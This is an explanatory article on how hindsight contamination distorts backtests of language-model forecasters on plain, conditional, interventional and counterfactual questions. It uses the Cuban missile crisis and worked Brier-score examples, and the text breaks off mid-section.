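# Hindsight contamination in tests of language models on historical conditional and counterfactual questions

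## Testing forecasts on the past, and the kinds of "what if" question

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes replies to questions. Researchers often test whether a model can forecast, or can reason about causes and strategy, by asking it about past events. They may ask whether a strike went ahead, what would follow if a government imposed a blockade, or what would have happened if the government had done something else. But the model may have read how the events turned out. Hindsight contamination is any influence on a model's answer from later information that the test forbids. It can make recall look like foresight, and it affects "what if" questions differently from plain predictions.

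### Backtests and the Brier score

The cleanest test of a forecaster uses events that have not happened yet. The evaluator collects forecasts and scores them once the questions resolve, meaning that their outcomes become known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider this ideal but note that it can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing new models as they come out. So researchers usually run a backtest (or retrodiction), in which a model answers questions that have already resolved, as if forecasting from an earlier date.

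That earlier date is the as-of date. The knowledge cutoff, the date when the developer says the model's training text ends, matters as much. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. The model has to reason about the answer if its training text ends before the outcome, but it may recall what newspapers reported if the text runs past it.

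*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) backtested models on 1,417 questions that forecasters had first faced in October 2025 and that resolved that December. The models searched a frozen store of about 10,000 pages per question instead of the live web, and the main comparison included only models with cutoffs before October 2025. When the team tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, it appeared to draw on later knowledge.

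Such tests usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that in October 1962 a forecaster gave a 70% chance that the Soviet Union would agree to take its missiles out of Cuba. It did agree, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it had refused, the score would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

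On a single question, forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores q(1 − q) + (p − q)² on average, and lower is better. The first term reflects the unpredictability of the event itself, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is zero only when p equals q.

Averages over many questions need more care. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% chance for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, averages about 0.10 and looks better. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions, and those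 scores can be close. In the test by Liptay and colleagues, the best of four AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131 and the next best 0.143. With gaps that small, a little knowledge of the outcomes could change the ranking.

### Four questions about October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is useful for distinguishing kinds of "what if" question because the people involved argued over the options in detail and the records survive. This outline follows *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Some of President Kennedy's advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, while others favoured stern warnings. On 22 October Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine".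 On 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the Soviet Union would dismantle and remove the missiles. Kennedy had by then offered a guarantee not to attack Cuba, and his brother had privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed.

Take 20 October as the as-of date, two days before the blockade order. Let Y stand for a Soviet agreement, by the end of November, to withdraw the missiles, and X for an American blockade. An evaluator could then ask:

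- Will the Soviet Union agree to withdraw the missiles by the end of November? This is a plain forecast, written P(Y).
- If the United States imposes a blockade, will the Soviet Union agree? This is a conditional question, written P(Y|X).
- If someone makes the president choose a blockade, whatever he would have preferred, will the Soviet Union agree? This is an interventional question, written P(Y|do(X)).
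- Given that Kennedy imposed a blockade and Khrushchev gave way, what would have happened had Kennedy ordered an air strike? This is a counterfactual question.

To answer the plain question, a forecaster has to average over everything Kennedy might do, including nothing. To answer the conditional question, the forecaster considers only the worlds in which a blockade occurs, for whatever reason. In those worlds, the blockade is also evidence about the president who chose it and the situation that led him to it. The "do" in the interventional question imposes the blockade from outside, so the blockade is not evidence about anything that came before it, and only its consequences matter.

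The counterfactual question differs because its starting point includes what happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this notation, writes it P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Khrushchev's retreat under the blockade is evidence about how much risk he would accept, and a good answer about the air strike ought to use it, although a forecaster on 20 October could not have done so.

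Kennedy's advisers asked questions of this sort themselves. *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba*, an American intelligence estimate from that month reproduced by Teaching American History, was written to assess probable Soviet reactions to several American options. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cited another estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through a blockade. He thought an air strike would very probably lead to an invasion and a major Soviet response, and could end in general war. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that a blockade would not end the missile threat and that using force later would bring greater losses. Kennedy expected that either course might bring a Soviet blockade of Berlin.

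### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

The difference between P(Y|X) and P(Y|not X) can be far from the effect of X. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Liptay and Schwarz work, gives an example. Its author asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage, first supposing that the US legislated a pause in the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and then supposing it did not. The model gave about 62% with the pause and about 8% without.

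The model's written rationale suggests that a shock, rather than the pause itself, explains why disaster was nearly eight times as likely given a pause. It put the chance of a pause at only 1.5% and argued that a government so opposed to one would change course only after some great shock. Such a shock would also make heavy damage more likely. The 62% therefore describes the sort of world in which a pause comes about, and is almost no evidence of what a pause does. FutureSearch considers it a well-reasoned conditional forecast, which seems right, but a legislator who took it as advice on how to vote would be badly misled.

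Hidden common causes of this kind are one source of the gap, and reverse causation is another. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions but that voters demand once emissions have risen, so emissions are higher in the worlds with a treaty. The essay also discusses a real betting market from 2022, whose prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. These prices fit two explanations. Bettors may have expected the zone to cause clashes and escalation, which Dynomight thinks is more likely, but they may also have thought that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would take other risks as well.

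In the Cuban case, McNamara told the meeting that a blockade meant negotiating, and that the United States would have to be prepared to give up missiles in Turkey and Italy. A president willing to bargain is therefore more likely both to choose a blockade and to get a settlement. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on 20 October there is a 50% chance that the president is willing to bargain. A willing president chooses a blockade 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 20% of the time. Under a blockade, the Soviets withdraw 90% of the time if the president is willing and 40% of the time if he is not.

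The president is then willing in 80% of the worlds with a blockade, so P(Y|X) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If someone imposes the choice from outside, the blockade is not evidence about the president, and the chance that he is willing stays at 50%. So P(Y|do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The 15-point difference arises entirely because a president who chooses a blockade is more likely to be willing.

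That second calculation requires knowing that willingness to bargain is the only thing that affects both the choice and the result. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the general rule that no amount of passive observation can answer an interventional question without an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. Randomising the decision would remove the difference between the two calculations, because a random choice carries no information about the person making it. Dynomight proposes that decision-makers do this occasionally.

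FutureSearch takes a more practical approach. It instructs its forecasting model to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome under each option separately. The company uses this approach only when one identifiable person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to undo. Kennedy's choice came fairly close to meeting all four conditions. However, the company bases its claim that the approach works on its own reading of the model's reasoning, and the track record it cites is that of the underlying forecaster. The company also says it has not fixed the AI pause example.

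### Only one branch has an outcome

Such evidence is hard to improve on because history happens only once. Kennedy imposed a blockade (the realised branch) and did not order an air strike (an unrealised branch). McNamara made forecasts about both, but only the one about the blockade can be checked against what happened: some Soviet ships turned back, and others let the US Navy stop them.

Forecasting platforms build this limit into their rules. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes paired questions such as whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and if it did not. The community gave 56% and 44%. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, so even a large error in the other forecast doesn't affect the score. The same would hold for Claude Opus 5's pair of forecasts about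 the pause. The model estimated a 98.5% chance that no pause would come, in which case its 62% forecast would never be tested.

Even on the realised branch, the score can favour the wrong answer to an interventional question. In the invented example, an evaluator might collect many crises like the Cuban one and keep those in which the president chose a blockade. The other side withdraws in 80% of them. A forecaster who gives the correct interventional answer, 0.65, averages a Brier score of 0.1825, while one who gives the conditional answer, 0.80, averages 0.16, which is better. The evaluator would therefore rank the second forecaster higher, even though the first answered the interventional question correctly. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, as do simulated worlds in which researchers can run both branches, but evaluators can't do either with historical crises.

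Counterfactual questions are harder still. Pearl observes that even a controlled experiment does not settle them, because nobody can go back and see how the patients who received a drug would have done without it. Historians can still learn more about the situation. After the Cold War, reunions of American and Soviet participants in the Cuban missile crisis revealed that the Soviets had nine tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion, and that field commanders had authority to fire them without asking Moscow (Harvard Gazette, 2007). On 20 October Kennedy's advisers did not know whether any nuclear warheads had reached the island. McNamara expected an air strike to lead to an invasion, so the revelation makes his fear of a strike look better founded. But this is still an argument about a war that did not happen, so there is no outcome to score it against.

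### What evaluators hope to learn

Evaluators accept these difficulties because advice on a decision depends on answers to such questions. In *Possible Worlds Series*, which introduced a set of paired questions on Metaculus in 2020, amanda@ought wrote that every decision involves an implicit conditional forecast, but conceded that it is hard to disentangle where the causality comes from. People have also long treated the ability to answer "what if" questions as a mark of understanding. In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer them for interventions it had not encountered before. Models now answer them fluently, and Claude Opus 5's argument about shocks is respectable causal reasoning, but it is harder to say how much of that fluency would remain in a case the model had never read about.

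Liptay and colleagues had expert human forecasters review 130 of the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts. The experts judged that most were still good forecasts, but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Errors about how the world works mostly concerned leaders' incentives and whether leaders would do what they said. In October 2025, for example, a Nigerian university lecturers' union began a two-week warning strike, and its president promised that the next phase would be total. The agent gave a 72% chance that a nationwide strike of at least a week would be declared before the end of the year. It treated this bargaining position as a commitment, although the union had left the decision for a later meeting at the same press conference. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December.

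Khrushchev's conduct poses a similar problem. On 24 October 1962 he called the blockade an act of aggression and said that Soviet ships would proceed to Cuba, but within a day or so some of them had turned back. A model that discounts his statement may have understood his position, or it may have learned the outcome in training, since accounts of how the crisis ended have been in print for decades. The agent that misjudged the Nigerian union could not have learned the outcome that way, because its training cutoff came before the strike began.

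## What hindsight contamination is

To find hindsight contamination, an evaluator must identify information from after the as-of date. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written reasoning into single claims and date each one to when the public first knew it or could have worked it out. A claim counts as a leak if that date is later than the as-of date.

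The information a test should forbid depends on whose position the model is in. Under the public-knowledge rule, a model answering as of 20 October 1962 could not use the existence of the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, because the public did not learn of them until two days later. An evaluator who wants the kind of advice Kennedy's advisers gave should allow it, since they already knew about the sites. A counterfactual question allows even later information. A model asked what would have happened if Kennedy had ordered an air strike can use the fact that Khrushchev backed down, although that fact would contaminate a forecast of how the crisis would end.

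Leaked information matters only if it affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues rerun the model on different subsets of its claims to estimate how much each claim moves the forecast, then calculate what share of the movement comes from leaked claims. They tested three models without search tools, telling each to respect the as-of date. The leaked share was 1.0% to 5.2% on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, and 0.6% or less on 827 questions that resolved after them, so the measure seems to respond to contamination. However, it covers only the reasoning a model writes down. A model could lean towards the right answer because of leaked information, defend that answer with facts from before the as-of date, and have a leaked share of zero.

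### How the outcome reaches the model

Contamination in ordinary benchmarks usually means that the training text contains a test item, perhaps with its answer. Developers can look for it by searching the training text for long strings of words that match the test. A backtest can be contaminated without any such match, and Zhang and Stadie explain why with a causal diagram. The state of the world after the as-of date determines the outcome of the question and also leads people to write about what happened. If they write before the model's cutoff, the model may train on their text.

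In the Cuban case, Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles settled the question. A model can learn the answer from later accounts of that decision, even if every copy of the question is deleted from the training text.

The ideal way to measure the effect would be to compare the model with a copy that had never read the later text. Nobody can remove text from a finished model's training, but Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison on a small scale. They continued training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that the first copy read news-style documents stating how certain forecasting questions had turned out, and the second read those documents with the outcomes removed. The number of documents per question varied at random from none to 64. The first copy had no advantage on questions with no documents, but its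 Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second copy's on questions with one document and 0.063 better on questions with 64.

Hindsight can enter a test through web search as well as through training text. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that Google searches restricted to earlier dates still returned a page revealing the answer for 41% of questions. Developers' stated training cutoffs are also unreliable.

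### Recency

A model also tends to do better on events near its cutoff for a legitimate reason. Suppose its training text ends in December 2025 and an evaluator asks about two elections, one in January 2026 and one in October 2026. The text cannot contain either result. It may include the candidates and the latest polls for the January election, but much of what it includes about the October election will be out of date by the time people vote. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency.

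Their twin experiment shows that recent background knowledge alone improved the model's forecasts. On the topics of the added documents, the copy that never saw an outcome still had a Brier score 0.036 better than the original model's.

Evaluators often check for contamination by testing whether a model does worse on questions that resolved later, but a model can also do worse on those questions because its knowledge is more out of date by then. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Relative to a crowd of human forecasters, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. The common check would have flagged all four as contaminated, even though the outcomes came after their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie also prove that an evaluator cannot distinguish the two effects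 from forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions there are.

For episodes from 1962, distance from the cutoff hardly matters, but a similar ambiguity remains. A model may do well on questions about the Cuban missile crisis because it was trained on documents from before the as-of date, which the test allows, or because it was trained on histories written afterwards.

### Hindsight bias in people

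People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so the sentence was false for three of the groups. In all 24 comparisons, which covered this war and three other cases, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than those who did not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

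Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The average difference was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication (a 2021 study with 890 participants) and two failed ones.

Hindsight bias is an error of judgment, whereas hindsight contamination is a failure to control what the forecaster knows. A model that gives a 99% chance of a Soviet withdrawal because it recalls how the Cuban missile crisis ended has used information the test was meant to exclude, but it has not misjudged anything. A model could also show hindsight bias about an event absent from its training text if the evaluator put the outcome in the prompt.

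Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses that second arrangement. Models read about an everyday situation and estimate how likely a particular result is. Some prompts leave out what happened, some disclose it and ask for the probability judged from the situation alone, and some also tell the model to set the outcome aside. The change in the answers measures hindsight bias, though Jhang cautions that the situations come from a public dataset, so models may still be relying partly on memory.

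Human hindsight may also affect what a model learns. The outcome that Fischhoff's students read about affected which facts they considered relevant, as well as the probabilities they gave. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians give too much prominence to the forces that triumphed. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2017) examine the same problem in Wikipedia in *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*. If later writers stress the facts that fit the ending, a model can learn their emphasis along with the facts. Its reasoning might then use only claims from before the as-of date, but select them in a way that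 nobody would have at the time.

### Full recall and partial evidence

Contamination can be a matter of degree. In October 2025, the Nigerian lecturers' union seemed to be heading for a long strike. The training data of a model with a 2026 cutoff might include a report that the union reached an agreement instead. Zhang and Stadie call this answer leakage. Or the data might include only a report that lecturers were marking examinations in November, which makes a long strike less likely without ruling one out. They call this evidence leakage.

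They describe both with one formula, which they call convex pull:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The honest forecast is the one the model would have made from legitimate information. The outcome is coded as 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. The extraction weight, w, ranges from 0 (no contamination) to 1 (full recall).

Suppose that the honest forecast is 0.4, the event happens, and w is 0.5. The model then forecasts 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Its Brier score falls from (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, an improvement of 0.27. Full recall would have brought the score down to zero, an improvement of 0.36, so the model has got 75% of the benefit from half of the pull. The same honest forecast gives these results for other weights:

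| Extraction weight | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the gain from full recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The first increases in contamination lower the Brier score most because the score squares the error. Contamination multiplies the error by 1 − w, so it multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the uncontaminated score is b0, contamination lowers it by b0 − (1 − w)²b0 = b0·w(2 − w).

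A little contamination can therefore matter a good deal. In the test by Liptay and colleagues, the best two agents' scores were 0.012 apart. An agent could gain that much by half-recalling the outcomes of about one question in 22, if those questions were like the one in the example. Recall helps much less on easy questions. If the honest forecast is 0.95 and the event happens, even full recall improves the score by only 0.0025. The damage depends on whether the leaks fall on surprising outcomes, so a test's average leakage rate is not very informative.

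The formula is a modelling assumption. It does not allow w to be negative, so it excludes leaked information that misleads. Such information surely exists. For example, an article from 2026 about a new strike threat might make a model overestimate the chance of a strike in late 2025.

Zhang and Stadie also checked the formula against their twin models. They estimated w from how far the added documents had moved the forecasts, and used it to predict the savings. On questions with 64 documents, the actual saving rose from 0.010 for the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 for the hardest, broadly as the formula implies. But the predicted saving for the hardest fifth was too high. The estimated weight there was only 0.16, against about 0.5 elsewhere, so the documents had the least influence where the outcome was most surprising. The formula seems a reasonable guide to which questions contamination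 distorts most, but using a single weight for every question is likely to exaggerate the worst cases. The weights come from extra training of one model and may not apply to others.

### Leakage through the choice of questions

A forecaster can also infer something about the outcome from an evaluator's choice of question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 might include it in a backtest because the answer was by then known to be no. A yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster who knows that the test took place in 2025 and contains only resolved questions can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Even a model trained only on text from before 2021 could do this if given this information about the test.

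The same thing happens with questions that ask whether an event will occur before a deadline. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the deadline, so if it has resolved before then, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) reports a related survivorship bias in Metaculus data and describes it as easy to eliminate.

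Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers, had it been true, by the time of the test. This rule excludes the Queen Elizabeth question from a test in 2025, even if the question was interesting in 2021.

Questions written from later news are harder to repair. Reporters write about schools that close and seldom about schools that stay open, so the answer to a question based on a news story tends to be yes. The question may also contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on part of this dataset and tested it on later questions, without giving it any news articles. It chose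 the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model from 2021 could not have recalled events from 2024, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

### Choosing historical "ifs"

The rule about confirming every answer is easy to satisfy for the Cuban missile crisis, because an evaluator can now establish whether the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles by the end of November 1962. Choosing the antecedents is harder.

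A conditional question can be scored only if its condition came true, so an evaluator may keep only the questions that meet this test. A forecaster who sees "If the United States imposes a blockade" can then infer that it did. That gives away the answer to any question in the same test about what Kennedy will choose, and it can distort the unconditional forecast of a Soviet withdrawal. It doesn't affect the answer to the conditional question itself, which already assumes a blockade. One remedy is to ask the same question about each option that Kennedy's advisers discussed, including the air strike, and to score only the answer about the blockade.

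Taking the options from documents of the time also guards against selection bias. Later historians mostly write about decisions they think made a difference, so a test built from their work would reward a model for always answering that the decision mattered. The evaluator should include decisions that turned out to change little, and crises that few people remember.

The wording needs similar care. Suppose the question is whether, under a blockade, the Soviets will withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to attack Cuba and a private assurance about missiles in Turkey. Like the question about the trash can, it is so specific that a forecaster could guess it happened. A question about whether the Soviets will withdraw the missiles by a given date reveals much less.

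*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) encountered both problems in astronomy, where it tested systems that propose research questions as if from an earlier date. One simple method generated questions about whether the conclusions of highly cited papers would hold up. It had the highest share of questions answered by later research, 30% by one count, partly because hindsight had influenced the choice of papers and partly because scientists tend to re-examine famous results. Another system's questions matched the phrasing of later papers, from 2021 to 2026, which suggests that it had learned from them. These results come from a pilot with ten questions per system, and a larger run led to changes in two of the pilot's three main observations, so the results are more useful as examples of the problem than as measurements of it.

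In questions about nuclear crises, the fact that the test exists is a clue that no choice of wording can remove. A forecaster who knows that someone is running the test decades later can infer that the Cuban missile crisis did not end in a war that destroyed civilisation. This helps with a plain forecast of how the crisis ended, and with a question about what would follow a blockade, because Kennedy chose the blockade. It is much weaker evidence about what would have followed an air strike, because the evaluator's survival shows only that civilisation survived what actually happened.

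## How a known outcome distorts conditional and counterfactual answers

A model that remembers how a crisis ended can answer a conditional question about it without considering the antecedent (the "if" clause). Suppose an evaluator asks whether the Soviets will withdraw their missiles if the United States imposes a blockade. Because the blockade happened, the evaluator scores the answer against what the Soviets did, as for the same question without the condition. A model that recalls the withdrawal gets an excellent Brier score even if it cannot predict how Khrushchev would respond to a blockade.

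### The questions that drop out

A question about an air strike that never happened might expose such a model, but the evaluator has to drop it because it has no outcome to check the answer against. The remaining questions all concern options that somebody chose, and people tend to choose what they expect to work.

This selection can hide a complete failure of causal reasoning even if nothing has leaked. Suppose that in many crises a leader has two options, one with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance, and always picks the better one. A forecaster who knows both probabilities averages a Brier score of 0.21 on the chosen options. A forecaster who gives every option a 70% chance, and therefore thinks the choice makes no difference, gets the same score. On the rejected options the first forecaster would still average 0.21 and the second 0.37, but nobody can score forecasts for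 options that were never tried.

People who design decision markets have studied a version of this problem. A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each option, whose prices guide a choice. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule always gives forecasters a reason to be honest. They may be able to talk the decision-maker out of an option, and their forecast for that option is then never scored. The standard remedy, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes, is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance. Scores for unlikely options can then be increased to make up for how rarely those options are chosen. For example, the score for an option with a 10% chance would be multiplied by ten.

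The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse, and the 2023 paper proposes scoring forecasts of observable proxies for the consequences instead. Neither idea helps much with the October 1962 air strike. The strike has no chance of happening by the time anyone writes the test, and it is hard to think of an observable proxy for the war that might have followed.

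### What recall does to the apparent effect

People usually ask conditional questions in pairs to learn the difference between the answers. Suppose an honest forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Soviet withdrawal with a blockade and 50% without one. Suppose also that nothing influences both the president's choice and the Soviet response, so the 10-point difference is the blockade's effect. The blockade and the withdrawal then both happen.

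With an extraction weight of 0.5 in the convex-pull formula of Zhang and Stadie, recall moves a forecast halfway towards the true outcome. If recall affects only the realised branch, the model gives 0.8 with a blockade and 0.5 without, and the apparent effect triples. If it affects both branches equally, the model gives 0.8 and 0.75, and the apparent effect halves. The Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.04 in both cases.

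| Weight with blockade | Weight without | Forecast with blockade | Forecast without | Apparent effect | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The three middle rows have the same score because the score depends only on the forecast with a blockade. Yet one row implies that the blockade helped a great deal, another that it hardly mattered, and another that it did harm. The last row has a perfect score but implies that the blockade had no effect.

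The row that applies presumably depends on what the model learned. If it learned that the blockade forced Khrushchev to back down, its forecast without a blockade may not change. If it learned only that the missiles left Cuba, its forecasts with and without a blockade may both rise. An evaluator can't tell from how much recall improved the Brier score whether the blockade's apparent effect is too large or too small.

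The error also depends on how the episode ended. If the Soviets had refused to withdraw, and recall of that outcome had affected only the answer for the realised branch, the estimated chance of a withdrawal with a blockade would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. The estimate without a blockade would have stayed at 0.5, so the blockade would seem to cut the chance of a withdrawal by 20 points.

Averaging over many crises hides this error. If the 60% estimate made without hindsight is well calibrated, 60% of such crises end in withdrawal, and the model estimates an effect of +30 points for those and −20 for the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 points, which is correct, although every individual estimate is wrong by 20 or 30 points. A researcher who used the model to rank past interventions by effectiveness would mostly get a list of those that happened to precede success.

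### Why a counterfactual question needs hindsight

Someone answering a counterfactual question may use the actual outcome as evidence. Pearl's method for doing so has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to infer facts about the situation that nobody observed directly. Action changes the antecedent but keeps those background facts fixed. Prediction works out what would follow.

*CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) uses an old example from philosophy to show why the second step matters. Given that President Kennedy died in Dallas, if Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot him, someone else did. But if Oswald had not shot him, and Oswald was acting alone, Kennedy would have lived. To evaluate the first claim, we keep the death fixed and revise the background to fit it, whereas for the second we keep the background fixed, including the absence of another gunman, and no longer assume the death.

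In an invented version of the Cuban case, the adversary is equally likely to be irresolute or resolute, and the president can't tell which. An irresolute adversary withdraws with probability 0.9 under a blockade and 0.5 under an air strike. A resolute one withdraws with probability 0.1 under either.

Before anything happens, the chance of a withdrawal if someone imposes an air strike is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The president then chooses a blockade, and the adversary withdraws. The three steps go as follows:

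1. An irresolute adversary withdraws under a blockade nine times as often as a resolute one, and the two were equally likely to begin with. The chance that this adversary is irresolute is now 0.9.
2. Replace the blockade with an air strike, and keep the 0.9.
3. The chance of a withdrawal under the strike is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The answer rises from 0.30 to 0.46 because the withdrawal is evidence that this adversary is irresolute. If an evaluator made the model forget the outcome, the model would answer 0.30, which is correct for the interventional question but not for the counterfactual one.

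Good reasoning and contamination can produce the same forecast here. A model could reach 0.46 by updating its assessment of the adversary, but leaked knowledge that pulled the forecast from 0.30 towards the true outcome with a weight of about 0.23 would give the same result.

### Luck in the other branch

The figure of 0.46 also depends on the assumption that chance in the two branches is independent once we know the adversary's type, so that a withdrawal under the blockade is evidence about that type but not about luck. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the issue with a dice game. To know what would have happened after a different move, we need to know whether the player would have got the same roll or a new one.

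Suppose that a single roll of a hundred-sided die determines what the adversary would do under a blockade and under an air strike. An irresolute adversary withdraws under a blockade on a roll of 1 to 90 and under a strike on 1 to 50, while a resolute one withdraws under either on 1 to 10. A withdrawal under the blockade is now evidence of a low roll as well as of an irresolute adversary, so the chance of a withdrawal under the strike rises to 0.60. If the adversary instead withdraws on low rolls under a blockade and on high rolls under a strike, with the same probabilities, that chance falls to 0.40.

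All of these versions predict a withdrawal 50% of the time under a blockade and 30% of the time under a strike. No experiment could tell them apart, however many crises it included, because each crisis shows the outcome of only one of the two actions.

*Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, data do not determine (in statistical terms, "identify") how a patient with a known outcome would have done under a different treatment decision. In its example, we know how a patient, Alex, did without treatment and want to know how Alex would have done with it. Even if doctors assign treatment as good as randomly among similar patients, two accounts of the world can imply identical data but different answers about Alex. The accounts differ in the correlation, ρ, between how a patient does with treatment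 and how the same patient does without it, among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

Suppose that patients like Alex average 50 on some health scale without treatment and 60 with it, and that scores vary equally in both cases. Alex scored 70 without treatment. If ρ is 0, that result has no bearing on how Alex would have done with treatment, and the best guess is 60. If ρ is 1, Alex's full 20-point advantage carries over, and the guess is 80. If ρ is 0.5, half of it carries over, and the guess is 70. Bodik observes that many standard methods implicitly assume one of the extremes. Some ignore the patient's actual result, and others add the average effect to it.

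The choice of ρ makes a large difference. In simulations with one patient characteristic, Bodik's method with the correct ρ had a mean squared error of 2.14 at ρ = 0, 1.63 at 0.5 and 0.08 at 1. A wrong ρ caused errors that more data did not remove, although even a rough idea of ρ was better than ignoring the actual outcome. He suggests that ρ is usually positive because hidden traits, such as a strong heart, help a patient with or without treatment. He recommends trying a range of plausible values and reporting how much the answer changes.

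Bodik begins with many treated and untreated patients, but an evaluator who asks about October 1962 has only one crisis and must also guess figures like the 0.9 and 0.5 above. If the answer key gives a single number for the air strike, the test partly measures whether the model shares the evaluator's unstated assumptions.

### Which later facts count

Only some later facts should stay fixed when we change the antecedent. In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) describes a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and who tells the mechanic, "If I had caught that plane I'd be half way to Paris by now." The mechanic has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that the traveller would be dead.

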